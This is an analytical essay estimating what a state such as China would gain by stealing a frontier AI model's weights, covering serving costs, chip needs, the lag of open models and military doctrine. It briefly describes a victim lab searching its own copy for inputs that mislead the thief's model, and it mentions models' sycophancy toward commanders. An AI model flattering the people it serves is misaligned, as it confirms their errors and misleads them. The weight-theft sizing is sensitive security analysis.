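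The Gillis listed Horowitz among the scholars who think hardware is fairly easy to copy, and quoted his warning that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, and the Gillis replied there, in *Correspondence* (2019). In his book, Horowitz places the main barrier in the armed force, while the Gillis place it in the factory. These positions can be compatible, since a state may fail at either point, but they lead to different expectations about a technology that needs no factory.

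Another critic, Robert Farley, objected that the two cases are too different to compare because *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis reply that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its time and relied on new turbines and aiming equipment. They add that the F-22 also improved on earlier stealth aircraft. This is a fair answer on *Dreadnought*, but two cases a century apart cannot show how much of the difference came from complexity rather than from the type of innovation or the countries involved.

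In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley also suggested that the Gillis' findings may apply only to the most complex systems, since many industrialized countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles. He added that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered in the second part of their reply that being second may be worth little, because a tiny defect can reveal an aircraft to an enemy searching for it. They conceded that good tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for inferior stealth.

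### Thefts that paid

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design spies had passed to Moscow. Soviet physicists did not have to find a working design themselves, but the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and plants that produced the plutonium, and it had the industry and the will to do so. Since a few bombs were enough to matter, it did not need the long production run that has troubled Chinese engine makers.

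Copying computers went less well. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies developed machines compatible with IBM's System/360, partly to run the software already written for it. The first entered use in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced a successor. Building a compatible machine was the slow part, and once one existed the software was easy to copy. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017), Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, and spying can also compete with a country's own research.

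American intelligence nevertheless thought that the Soviet armed forces gained a great deal from theft. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) cites a 1985 CIA assessment that drew on classified Soviet documents. It concluded that virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year by the early 1980s, benefited from Western documents and hardware. The CIA estimated that theft could cut up to two years from a project at an advanced stage and up to five from one at an early stage. These estimates measure research time, not the quality of the weapons. Despite these savings, the Soviet defence industry fell further behind over the same period.

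The best measurement of what espionage is worth comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service left unusually complete records. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) linked reports from the service's informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 to each industrial sector's total factor productivity, which is the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Meyersson and Glitz (2017), in the working paper of the same title, say that the data cover the entire flow of information from these informants. They could therefore test whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors that received more stolen information.

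East Germany's spying on West Germany narrowed the productivity gap between them, but East Germany remained far behind. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information, a measure of how much that flow usually varies, cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity had been 50 percent of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 43 percent without the spying.

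A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and sectors already close to the West German frontier gained the most. The second finding fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since a strong sector has the people and equipment to use what it receives. A country with good AI companies, such as China, has less need of a stolen model but is better able to use one, and in the East German data the ability to use information seems to have mattered more. The study covers only civilian industry, though, so it doesn't show how much an army would gain.

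China has built institutions for taking in foreign technology. Cheung describes an official sequence of "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate". The first step is to obtain the technology by purchase, partnership or spying. Digestion means analysing it. According to a 2006 assessment, China had about 50,000 people in some 400 centres that analysed and distributed scientific and technical information. In absorption, engineers combine the foreign technology with their own, and in re-innovation they turn the result into a new product. Cheung regards the ability to obtain and understand knowledge as only potential absorptive capacity, which a country realizes when it produces something.

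By his account, the process brought key parts of the Chinese defence industry forward by one or two generations from the 1990s, and the largest gains came from access to the factories and engineers of the former Soviet Union. Face-to-face contact with people who had built the weapons presumably passed on know-how that documents would have missed. The main bottleneck was the last step, because China lacked the advanced manufacturing to make precise products.

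### What changes when the stolen thing already works

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids this bottleneck. Computers copy files exactly and check the copies automatically, so the thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first. Much of an AI company's tacit knowledge is about training, such as knowing which data to use or how to tell when a training run is going wrong. The weights contain the results of that knowledge, so the thief benefits without having to learn it. The closest equivalent in aviation would be a finished F-22 that China could copy for free.

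The thief could study the weights, fine-tune them and use the model to generate training data, but would still not be able to train the next model, because the weights do not show how the company will build it. The Gillis' argument therefore still applies to a rival that wants to lead in AI development, but much less to one that wants to use a single good model for as long as it stays useful.

For a stolen model, the closest equivalent to a factory is the stock of chips that run it. The Soviet Union got around its propeller problem in the early 1980s by buying milling machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. A state can likewise buy, smuggle or eventually make chips, and it can then use them for any model.

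The Gillis' point about specialized skills also favours the thief here. Germany caught up with *Dreadnought* because Krupp and the chemical firms could apply civilian and general industrial skills to warships. China's AI companies could likewise apply their existing skills to a stolen model. Running a large model for an army's translators takes almost the same skills as running one for paying customers, so the case looks more like *Dreadnought* than the stealth fighter.

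A copied model also tolerates imperfect engineering better than a copied stealth aircraft does. If the thief's software runs the model at half the proper speed, the model still translates documents, only more slowly or at greater cost. Engineers can find many mistakes in minutes by asking the model questions, with no risk of destroying an engine. This tolerance disappears when an enemy is trying to exploit small faults, as in target recognition or network defence.

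### The know-how a thief still needs

Running a frontier model, called serving it, requires software that divides the model among many chips, passes partial results between them and groups requests to keep the chips busy. A developer usually has its own serving software, which a thief may not have taken. But free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do the same job for open-weight models, and companies such as Fireworks AI run these models without help from the people who trained them. This is strong evidence that a competent outsider can serve a model from its weights.

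An unpublished model is harder to get working because the thief may lack the code that sets out the order of the calculations. The file gives clues, since it contains blocks of numbers whose sizes limit how they can fit together, and most large language models have a similar basic structure. A badly wrong guess produces nonsense, but a slightly wrong one may produce fluent, slightly worse answers, which is harder to notice. The thief could look for such errors by asking the developer's paid service the same questions, if it can get access, and comparing the answers. Moving the model to a different make of chip would take further work. Skilled engineers could probably do all this in weeks or months, though no public case provides a figure.

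China has such engineers at companies like Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which build and run their own large models and both face American accusations of distillation. It is less clear whether the armed forces could put these people to work on a stolen model. Cheung thinks that intelligence collected by the PLA probably reaches only the military part of the system for analysing foreign technology. If the PLA guarded stolen weights as closely, the engineers who know most about running models might never see them. Sharing the weights with companies would give the PLA access to their skills but increase the risk of exposure.

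Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* distinguishes a country's capacity to make new advances from its capacity to spread them through many kinds of work, and finds China weaker at spreading them. The evidence includes China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. A few excellent teams would be enough to get a stolen model running at one site, but adapting it for hundreds of military units would take many more people.

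Connecting a model to tools is a separate job that requires software to turn the model's output into commands and return the results. Programmers can get free software of this kind, and the leak of Claude Code's source showed how one leading company does it. But no public tool comes with connections to the PLA's own records and command systems, so engineers would have to build these with the cooperation of the offices that own them. The Gillis expected the same difficulty in 2019, writing that states would need heavy investment and much trial and error to integrate AI into weapons.

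The developer also knows more about the model's faults than a thief does. Its staff have tested the model for months and received complaints from users, so they know where it tends to invent facts or lose track of a long task. They publish some of this, and the thief can rediscover more by testing. Neither knows how the model performs on Chinese military material, because the developer has never tried it on any.

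The victim has another advantage over the thief because it still has the same weights. If it knows which model the thief took, its engineers can search their own copy for inputs that mislead it, then try to place those inputs where the thief's model will read them. Fine-tuning changes the stolen copy and may weaken some of these attacks, but the thief could not be sure which. A fighter's makers also know its weak points, but they cannot test millions of attacks on an identical copy in a day. The threat matters most when the model reads material that an enemy can influence, such as intercepted messages or public websites, and least when it drafts routine paperwork.

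An armed force with a perfectly working copy still has to learn how to use it. At Jutland the two fleets had similar equipment, but German gunnery got worse during the day while British gunnery improved, which the Gillis attribute to better British drill, tactics and experience. The analyst Ecklebe makes a related criticism of China in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). He argues that Chinese experts overestimate the role of technology in American stealth operations and neglect tactics, and that China has therefore spent heavily on better sensors in response.

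The United States may have the same problem. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz again worried that the country could adopt AI more slowly than China, and named old bureaucracies, budgeting systems and the relationship between the executive and Congress as the likely causes.

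## What theft saves in money, and for how long

Theft removes much of a frontier model's financial intensity, because a finished model can spread like any other program. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone. An autonomous version could look the same from outside, because only the software would differ.

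The thief still has to pay for chips, electricity, a secure building, engineers and the work of connecting the model to other systems. Most of the cost depends on how many people or programs use the model at once. The total can be as little as a few hundred thousand dollars a year, or as much as it cost to train the model.

### What it costs to make a model

Developers rarely disclose what they spend on training. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, instead estimates how many calculations were used to train each model. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. It marks both figures as speculative and gives none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It is more confident in its estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from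 April 2026.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on paper. If the developers used similar chips at 40 percent of that speed and rented them for $2 an hour each, these figures imply that training Grok 4 would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $690 million. GPT-5 would have cost about $92 million and DeepSeek V4 Pro about $13 million. Each estimate covers one successful training run and leaves out experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, which may well cost a developer more than the final run.

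A thief saves that whole cost only if it would otherwise have paid a similar amount, and the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. It reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better training methods halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. If language models followed the same path, matching a $690 million training run would cost about $190 million a year later. A state that was going to train its own matching model in a year would therefore save about $190 million, plus the cost of the research, by stealing one now.

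A state that would otherwise have downloaded an open-weight model saves nothing on training by stealing one, because the open model was free. It gains a better model, and the value of that depends on how much better the stolen model is and how long it stays better.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

Developers of closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so any calculation has to assume one. If the stolen model has one trillion parameters (weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is 1,000 gigabytes. Some open-weight models are in this range. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 744 billion parameters, according to Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

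To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the 1,000 gigabytes of weights need at least 13 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so the thief would use two servers. Their 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes, leaving 280 for working memory, which stores data about the text being processed.

Sixteen chips may be too few for a trillion-parameter model. Commey notes that Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (chips designed for AI). At one byte per parameter, K3 would fit on 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so Moonshot recommends nearly twice the minimum. In the same proportion, a trillion-parameter model would need about two dozen chips. The comparison is rough, since Moonshot may have had other chips or another storage format in mind.

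Now suppose that 10,000 staff use the model in their daily work. Assume that:

- each person sends 20 requests in an eight-hour day;
- each answer, including any reasoning the user does not see, is 1,000 tokens long;
- traffic at the busiest times is three times the average;
- one 16-chip copy writes 2,000 tokens a second in total when it serves many people at once;
- reading the requests takes a negligible amount of time.

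The staff then need 10,000 × 20 × 1,000 = 200 million tokens a day. Spread over 28,800 seconds, that is about 6,900 tokens a second on average and about 20,800 at the busiest times. At 2,000 tokens a second per copy, handling the busiest times takes 10.4 copies, so the force needs 11, or 176 chips.

The speed of each copy is the least certain assumption. At 500 tokens a second the force would need 672 chips, and at 10,000 it would need 48. One outside comparison suggests that the assumed 2,000 is low. At that speed, 16 chips would take about 14 hours to write 100 million tokens and cost about $440. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, the run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a later Zhipu model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures are not fully comparable, because the models probably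 read much more text than they wrote, and reading is cheaper.

Running AI agents takes far more chips than serving office staff. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools and checking the results. Suppose a force runs 5,000 agents at once and each writes an average of 20 tokens a second. Producing those 100,000 tokens a second would take 50 copies of the model, or 800 chips. But each agent also has to keep its task in working memory. If a task takes up 100,000 tokens at 70 kilobytes each, an agent needs 7 gigabytes, and the 280 gigabytes spare in each copy can hold only 40 agents. The force would then need 125 copies, or 2,000 chips, to hold all 5,000. Software that moved an agent's memory elsewhere while the agent waited for a tool would bring the number down towards 800.

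The table adds a much larger group of agents. The figures are based on the assumptions that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and that the force pays $2 per chip-hour all year.

| Use | Copies | Chips | Power | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 16 | 24 kilowatts | $0.3 million |
| 10,000 staff | 11 | 176 | 260 kilowatts | $3 million |
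| 5,000 agents | 125 | 2,000 | 3 megawatts | $35 million |
| 100,000 agents | 2,500 | 40,000 | 60 megawatts | $700 million |

Running 100,000 agents for a year costs about as much as the training run for Grok 4. It also takes about 40,000 chips, roughly enough to do that training run in a year. A state that can run a stolen model on this scale therefore has roughly the computing power to train one, though it might lack the know-how. Theft saves the most for a state with few chips, but that state can't run many copies.

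The rental price covers electricity and an ordinary building, but not guarded sites or the engineers who run the system and connect it to the force's records. Fifty engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year, more than three times as much as the chips for 10,000 staff. Secrecy also makes chips harder to share. If security rules require each of 40 headquarters to have its own isolated copy of the model, the force needs at least 640 chips, even though 176 in one place could serve the same people.

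### The PLA's access to chips

The best public evidence on the PLA's chips comes from its own purchasing notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related notices that the PLA published over three years. In hundreds of them, the PLA asked for advanced AI hardware of American design. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which American export controls cover, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s are enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter model. But the laboratory wanted them for versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, and at one byte per parameter either model would fit on a single H100.

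In other notices, the PLA asked for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, and for time on a supercomputer whose owner could also supply older Nvidia chips. The PLA may not have received what it asked for, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot tell from the notices how many American chips it uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and many of the notices do require Chinese technology. The PLA could prefer domestic chips and still ask for American ones when the domestic ones fall short.

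Chinese chips may be good enough to run models. Remler reports that GLM-5, which is only about a quarter smaller than the model in the example, is compatible with Huawei chips. China's civilian companies also serve far more users than the PLA would need to. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users during the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, which is 5,000 times the 10,000 staff in the example. According to Remler, no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party's requests, though practical obstacles slow the military's use of civilian technology.

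American export rules have also loosened a little. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of H200-class chip exports to eligible Chinese buyers, which presumably do not include the PLA. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would just fit on a single server with eight of them.

A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to stop the PLA from running a stolen model for tens of thousands of staff or a few thousand agents. It could well limit the PLA to far fewer than 100,000 agents, because running that many would take tens of thousands of chips that the companies training China's own models also want. Chips would therefore limit the gain from theft mainly if the PLA wants a huge automated workforce rather than a good assistant for its officers.

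### The lead over free models

A thief can benefit for roughly as long as the stolen model stays ahead of the best model the thief could get legally, which for most states is an open-weight model. Epoch AI measured this lead for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lead averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

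The lag grows to six months if the open model has to beat the older closed model's score outright. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Four months therefore looks like a low estimate. Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

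Other measurements of the lag from 2026 range from three to eight months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from February on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on longer ones, a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which was out by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

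On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

The lead could be longer if the thief took an unreleased model, because a company may test a model or hold it back for months before release. The lead is shorter if the model has been on sale for a while.

A six-month lead also matters more in some uses than in others. Pilz and colleagues point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing. If open models already translate well enough for a staff officer, a stolen model gives that officer very little. They also note that a small advantage can bring large rewards when models compete directly. An attacker who finds a network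 flaw a week before the defender may have enough time to exploit it.

### The lead against the adoption lag

If open models keep catching up at the same pace, the stolen model's lead over them when the force first uses it equals its initial lead minus the adoption lag.

| Lead on the day of the theft | In use after 3 months | In use after 12 months | In use after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | level | 9 months behind | 21 months behind |
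| 6 months | 3 months ahead | 6 months behind | 18 months behind |
| 8 months | 5 months ahead | 4 months behind | 16 months behind |
| 12 months (unreleased model) | 9 months ahead | level | 12 months behind |

"Behind" means that a better model is free to download by then. So a force that takes a year to get its first model working gains nothing from stealing a released one, at least by these figures. It would do better to put the newest open model into the system it has built.

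The subtraction assumes that substitutes arrive on schedule, whereas Commey treats their arrival as random. He compares four policies for a laboratory with a powerful model: keeping it under control, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. While a laboratory withholds a model, both sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, can look for substitutes. He assumes that defenders take longer to find one, about 1.43 years on average, so withholding a model can delay defenders more than adversaries.

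His baseline assumes that everyone can use a published model at once. He then drops that assumption and gives each group a delay of up to nine months between publication and effective use. A group gains the capability when its delay ends or when it finds a usable substitute, whichever comes first. When he varies the delays, immediate publication with safeguards beats a head start for selected defenders only if defenders put the model to use sooner than adversaries, who receive the file on the same day.

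The same arithmetic works for theft, which Commey does not analyse in this way. Write λ for the yearly rate at which the thief would find a usable substitute by other routes, and ℓ for the adoption lag in years. The theft matters only if no substitute has arrived by time ℓ, which has probability e^(−λℓ). With a constant rate, the thief would then have had to wait another 1/λ years on average, however long it had already waited. So

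expected time gained from theft = e^(−λℓ) ÷ λ.

Two values of λ show the range. One is 0.75, the rate for all routes other than theft in the earlier example based on Commey's baseline. The other is 2, which makes the average wait six months, close to the measured open-weight lag.

| Average wait for a substitute | No adoption lag | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months (λ = 0.75) | 16 months | 13.3 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
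| 6 months (λ = 2) | 6 months | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 0.1 months |

Under Commey's approach, the gain shrinks but never reaches zero, because there is always some chance that no substitute has turned up. Open models have arrived fairly regularly, so plain subtraction is probably the better guide where they are the main alternative. Commey's approach suits a capability that companies do not publish, where the other ways to get it are leaks or another theft.

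His rates are illustrations, and he warns that the lag between release dates does not measure how long a particular actor needs to get a substitute. He also defines a substitute by task, so a model that can find software flaws may still be unable to carry out an attack by itself. The same theft can therefore give a lead of several months in one task and none in another.

How long the thief's opponent takes to adopt the model also matters. If the PLA took nine months to start using a stolen American model and American forces took a year, the PLA would be using it first.

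### First adoption and later swaps

A lag of 12 or 24 months is plausible for a force that is adopting its first model. It has to buy servers, build a secure network, connect its records, write rules, train staff and win approval. Most of that work stays useful when a newer model comes out. Engineers can load the new weights on the same servers and keep the same connections, although they have to redo any fine-tuning and testing. The Pentagon's target for fielding new models quickly makes sense only if replacing a model is much faster than starting from nothing.

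The value of a theft depends heavily on whether the force already has a working system. If the stolen model has a six-month lead over open models and first adoption takes 12 months, the thief gains nothing. If the force already has a working system and can change models in a month, it gets five months of use. If it could also repeat the theft every six months, it would be ahead of the open models most of the time.

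A PLA unit can use open-weight models such as DeepSeek or Qwen to learn which tasks suit a language model, how to check its answers and which offices have to cooperate. This is the slow part of adoption, and the unit can do it before it has a better model. After that, access to a better model may be the main limit, and getting one would help immediately. A theft that would have been nearly useless to the PLA in 2024 could therefore be valuable a few years later, even if the stolen model's lead over open models were no larger.

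The PLA appears to be getting this practice. McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, draft documents and analyse flight paths, and another for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". That wording suggests at least one buyer wanted to be able to switch models. The notices do not show whether the systems worked or whether anyone used them.

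A swap is quick only if the new model fits on the old chips. A unit that has practised with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen can run it on one H100 but would need 16 for the stolen model in the example. A unit already running GLM-5 would need only about a third more memory. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. If that continues, a unit that cannot get 16 chips for a stolen model could wait a year and run a model about as good on one.

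## Doctrine: what a military wants an AI model to do

A unit with a secure network, enough chips and some practice with free models can start running a stolen model quickly, but its officers still have to know what to use it for. Much of that knowledge comes from doctrine, a military's settled and usually written ideas about how to fight, including which targets matter most, which units work together and who may make which decisions. Two armies with the same weights and the same number of chips could gain very different amounts of power from them because one had worked out a better use.

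### Equal equipment, unequal results

Horowitz gives an example from land warfare in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In the mid-nineteenth century, countries across Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces to a campaign quickly. Its lead lasted only until rival armies reorganized to do the same.

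In the Battle of France in 1940, which Germany won in six weeks, the two sides also had the same kinds of equipment. The Germans massed their tanks with motorized infantry and air support and drove them deep behind the front, while the French had spread many of theirs along the line to help the infantry.

Doctrine was not the only cause. In 1940 the Allies also misjudged where the main attack would come and sent some of their best troops into Belgium. But a lack of access to the technology cannot explain either defeat, and in 1870 the French infantry even had a better rifle than the Prussians.

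The theft of a model would create a similar situation. Both sides would have the model, and the advantage would go to whichever found the better way to use it.

### Sustaining and disruptive uses

Militaries accept sustaining uses of a new technology, which improve what they already do, much more easily than disruptive uses, which threaten their tasks, their structure or the people who run them.

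Horowitz's example of a sustaining use is Project Maven, an American programme to develop software that finds and labels objects in drone video without reducing any pilot's status.

His main example of a disruptive use is battle management, in which software coordinates many sensors and weapons during a fight. The political scientist Stephen Rosen has found that promoting people with new expertise is critical to adopting an innovation, so the new specialists that battle management needs would also have to rise through the ranks. Battle management may also make large numbers of cheap, networked drones more useful than a few expensive crewed aircraft. Fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which has been relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft.

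The US Navy faced a similar choice with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The navy could have developed it into a stealthy armed aircraft for dangerous airspace, but spent the money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters such as the F-35. Horowitz sees this as bureaucratic resistance. The choice alone does not prove that, since extending fighters' range is an ordinary reason to buy tankers. But it does suggest that the same technology can be sustaining when it helps pilots, as by refueling their fighters, or disruptive when it replaces them.

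A stolen language model would have uses of both kinds, and the PLA's purchasing notices give an idea of the range. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes requests for software to translate Ukrainian texts, write weekly and monthly reports, predict the course of political events and help commanders plan a response to them. Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

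| Use of the model | What the force has to change | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Translating documents and broadcasts | Very little, since the same offices do the same work faster | Sustaining |
| Drafting reports and summarizing intelligence | Staff have to learn to check the output | Sustaining |
| Drafting campaign plans | Little if the plan is one draft among several, a lot if commanders come to rely on it over their planning staff | Either |
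| Recommending targets | Who approves a strike, on what evidence and how fast | Closer to disruptive |
| Coordinating drones, ships and aircraft in battle | Specialists, careers, and authority over other services' weapons | Disruptive |

Drone swarms, in the last row, also face a technical limit. The drones must react within fractions of a second and adapt when the enemy shoots some of them down, which is a job for small, fast programs on or near the aircraft. A large language model would more plausibly turn a commander's order into tasks for those programs, or help engineers write the programs. A stolen model would therefore help least, at least directly, with drone swarms, the use that requires the most reorganization.

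### The PLA's plans for AI

Chinese leaders describe their military's modernization in three stages. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) defines mechanization as fielding modern equipment, informatization as linking that equipment to networks, and intelligentization as building AI and other new technologies into the whole force. The PLA declared mechanization complete in 2020, and that same year the leadership decided to advance all three stages together by 2027.

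The interest in information goes back to the Gulf War of 1991. Sam Bresnick, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, explains that Chinese strategists were impressed by American forces' ability to see the battlefield clearly, decide quickly and strike precisely. They responded with two related concepts.

System destruction warfare means attacking what holds an enemy force together, such as its communications, sensors, command posts and supply lines, instead of destroying its ships and tanks one by one. The Pentagon thinks this is probably China's main theory of warfare. Multi-domain precision warfare, which the PLA first set out in 2021 according to SpaceNews, is one way to do this. The PLA would use AI and large-scale data analysis to find weak points in an enemy's network on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, and hit them with precise strikes.

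PLA planners who wanted to stop an American carrier group from operating near Taiwan could look for weak points in the tankers, satellite links, ports and stores of spare parts it depends on. Information about these is scattered through satellite images, ship-tracking data, intercepted messages, contracts and news reports. Specialised programs can process the images and radar signals, and a language model can read the text, connect it with the other programs' results and suggest which depot or link the group could least do without. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a similar system, in which "large foundation models" would work alongside specialised ones on video, images, speech, text and code. A stolen model could serve as one of those foundation models.

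Chinese military thinking about AI only partly fits today's models, because strategists developed it before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Iida (2022) describes a PLA debate about warfare in which officers and AI systems would make decisions together and uncrewed systems would do most of the fighting at the front. These ideas give the PLA a direction, but a brigade's staff would still need a procedure for checking a model's plan and rules about when to reject it.

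### What the PLA thinks of its officers

The PLA also wants AI because its leaders doubt the ability of many of their own officers. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko 2019) collects the slogans that Chinese military media use to criticize the force. The "Two Inabilities", which the PLA revived in 2013, are that it cannot yet fight a modern war well enough and that officers at all levels cannot command one well enough. The more specific "Five Incapables" of 2015 are that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

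These slogans are partly exhortation, and "some" could mean a few officers or most of them. Blasko thinks the slogans are sincere because the PLA publishes them mainly in Chinese for its own members and rarely in English. They are also several years old, and the PLA has reorganized and trained a great deal since.

Recent procurement suggests that the PLA still doubts its officers' abilities. Probasco and colleagues conclude that decision-support systems matter particularly to the PLA because it sees them as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. China has also not fought a major war for more than four decades, and according to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), the PLA uses AI-based wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience.

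A strong language model might help with several of the Five Incapables. It could summarize a confused situation, explain an order from above or list options that a tired staff had missed. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also have trouble noticing when the model misjudges it. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports a warning in the PLA's own newspaper that models tend to agree with their users and could confirm choices that commanders had already made. A stolen model would keep any such tendency that its developer had not removed.

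### Whether the doctrine makes adoption easier

The Royal Navy's trouble with carriers began with how it saw its main job. The PLA's leaders, by contrast, have declared that future wars will depend on information and AI, so an officer who proposes a new use for a model can present it as carrying out official policy. This should lower the organizational demand of adoption, at least for uses that fit the two concepts.

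The political system may push in the same direction. Horowitz thinks autocracies will want to hand some military decisions to algorithms because they distrust their own people. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the possibility that, if corruption among senior officers continues, China's leadership could turn to AI for command as a protection against disloyalty. In that case, distrust of officers would speed up adoption.

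The opposing argument is that the same distrust will keep AI away from the people who could use it best. PLA units make decisions through party committees. According to *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders*, a commander may decide alone when time is short, but the whole committee remains responsible. *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA* gives a stricter account, in which the commander and the political officer have an equal say and neither may act alone. Either way, an officer has good reason to consult others before acting on a model's advice. The China specialist Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this dual command may hinder rapid decisions with AI.

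An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter for a stolen model. Suppose that analysing a target takes staff an hour by hand, five minutes with an open-weight model and one minute with a stolen one. Suppose also that one force takes two hours to approve a strike and another takes ten minutes.

| Time from first report to approved strike | By hand | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
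|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes two hours | 180 minutes | 125 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Approval takes ten minutes | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |

The stolen model saves each force four minutes compared with the open model. That is about 3 percent of the slow force's total time and about 27 percent of the fast force's. The slow force gains almost nothing from the theft when targeting a ship that keeps moving.

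Besides offering speed, the stolen model could help by finding targets that the open one misses. The PLA would still benefit if a committee approved these targets slowly, provided that they stayed in place, as ports, fuel depots and satellite ground stations do. It could plan an opening attack on them months in advance, at a few headquarters, with a small trusted staff. Central control would therefore hinder the PLA little in preparing that attack, but much more in the fighting that followed. System destruction warfare gives considerable weight to such fixed targets.

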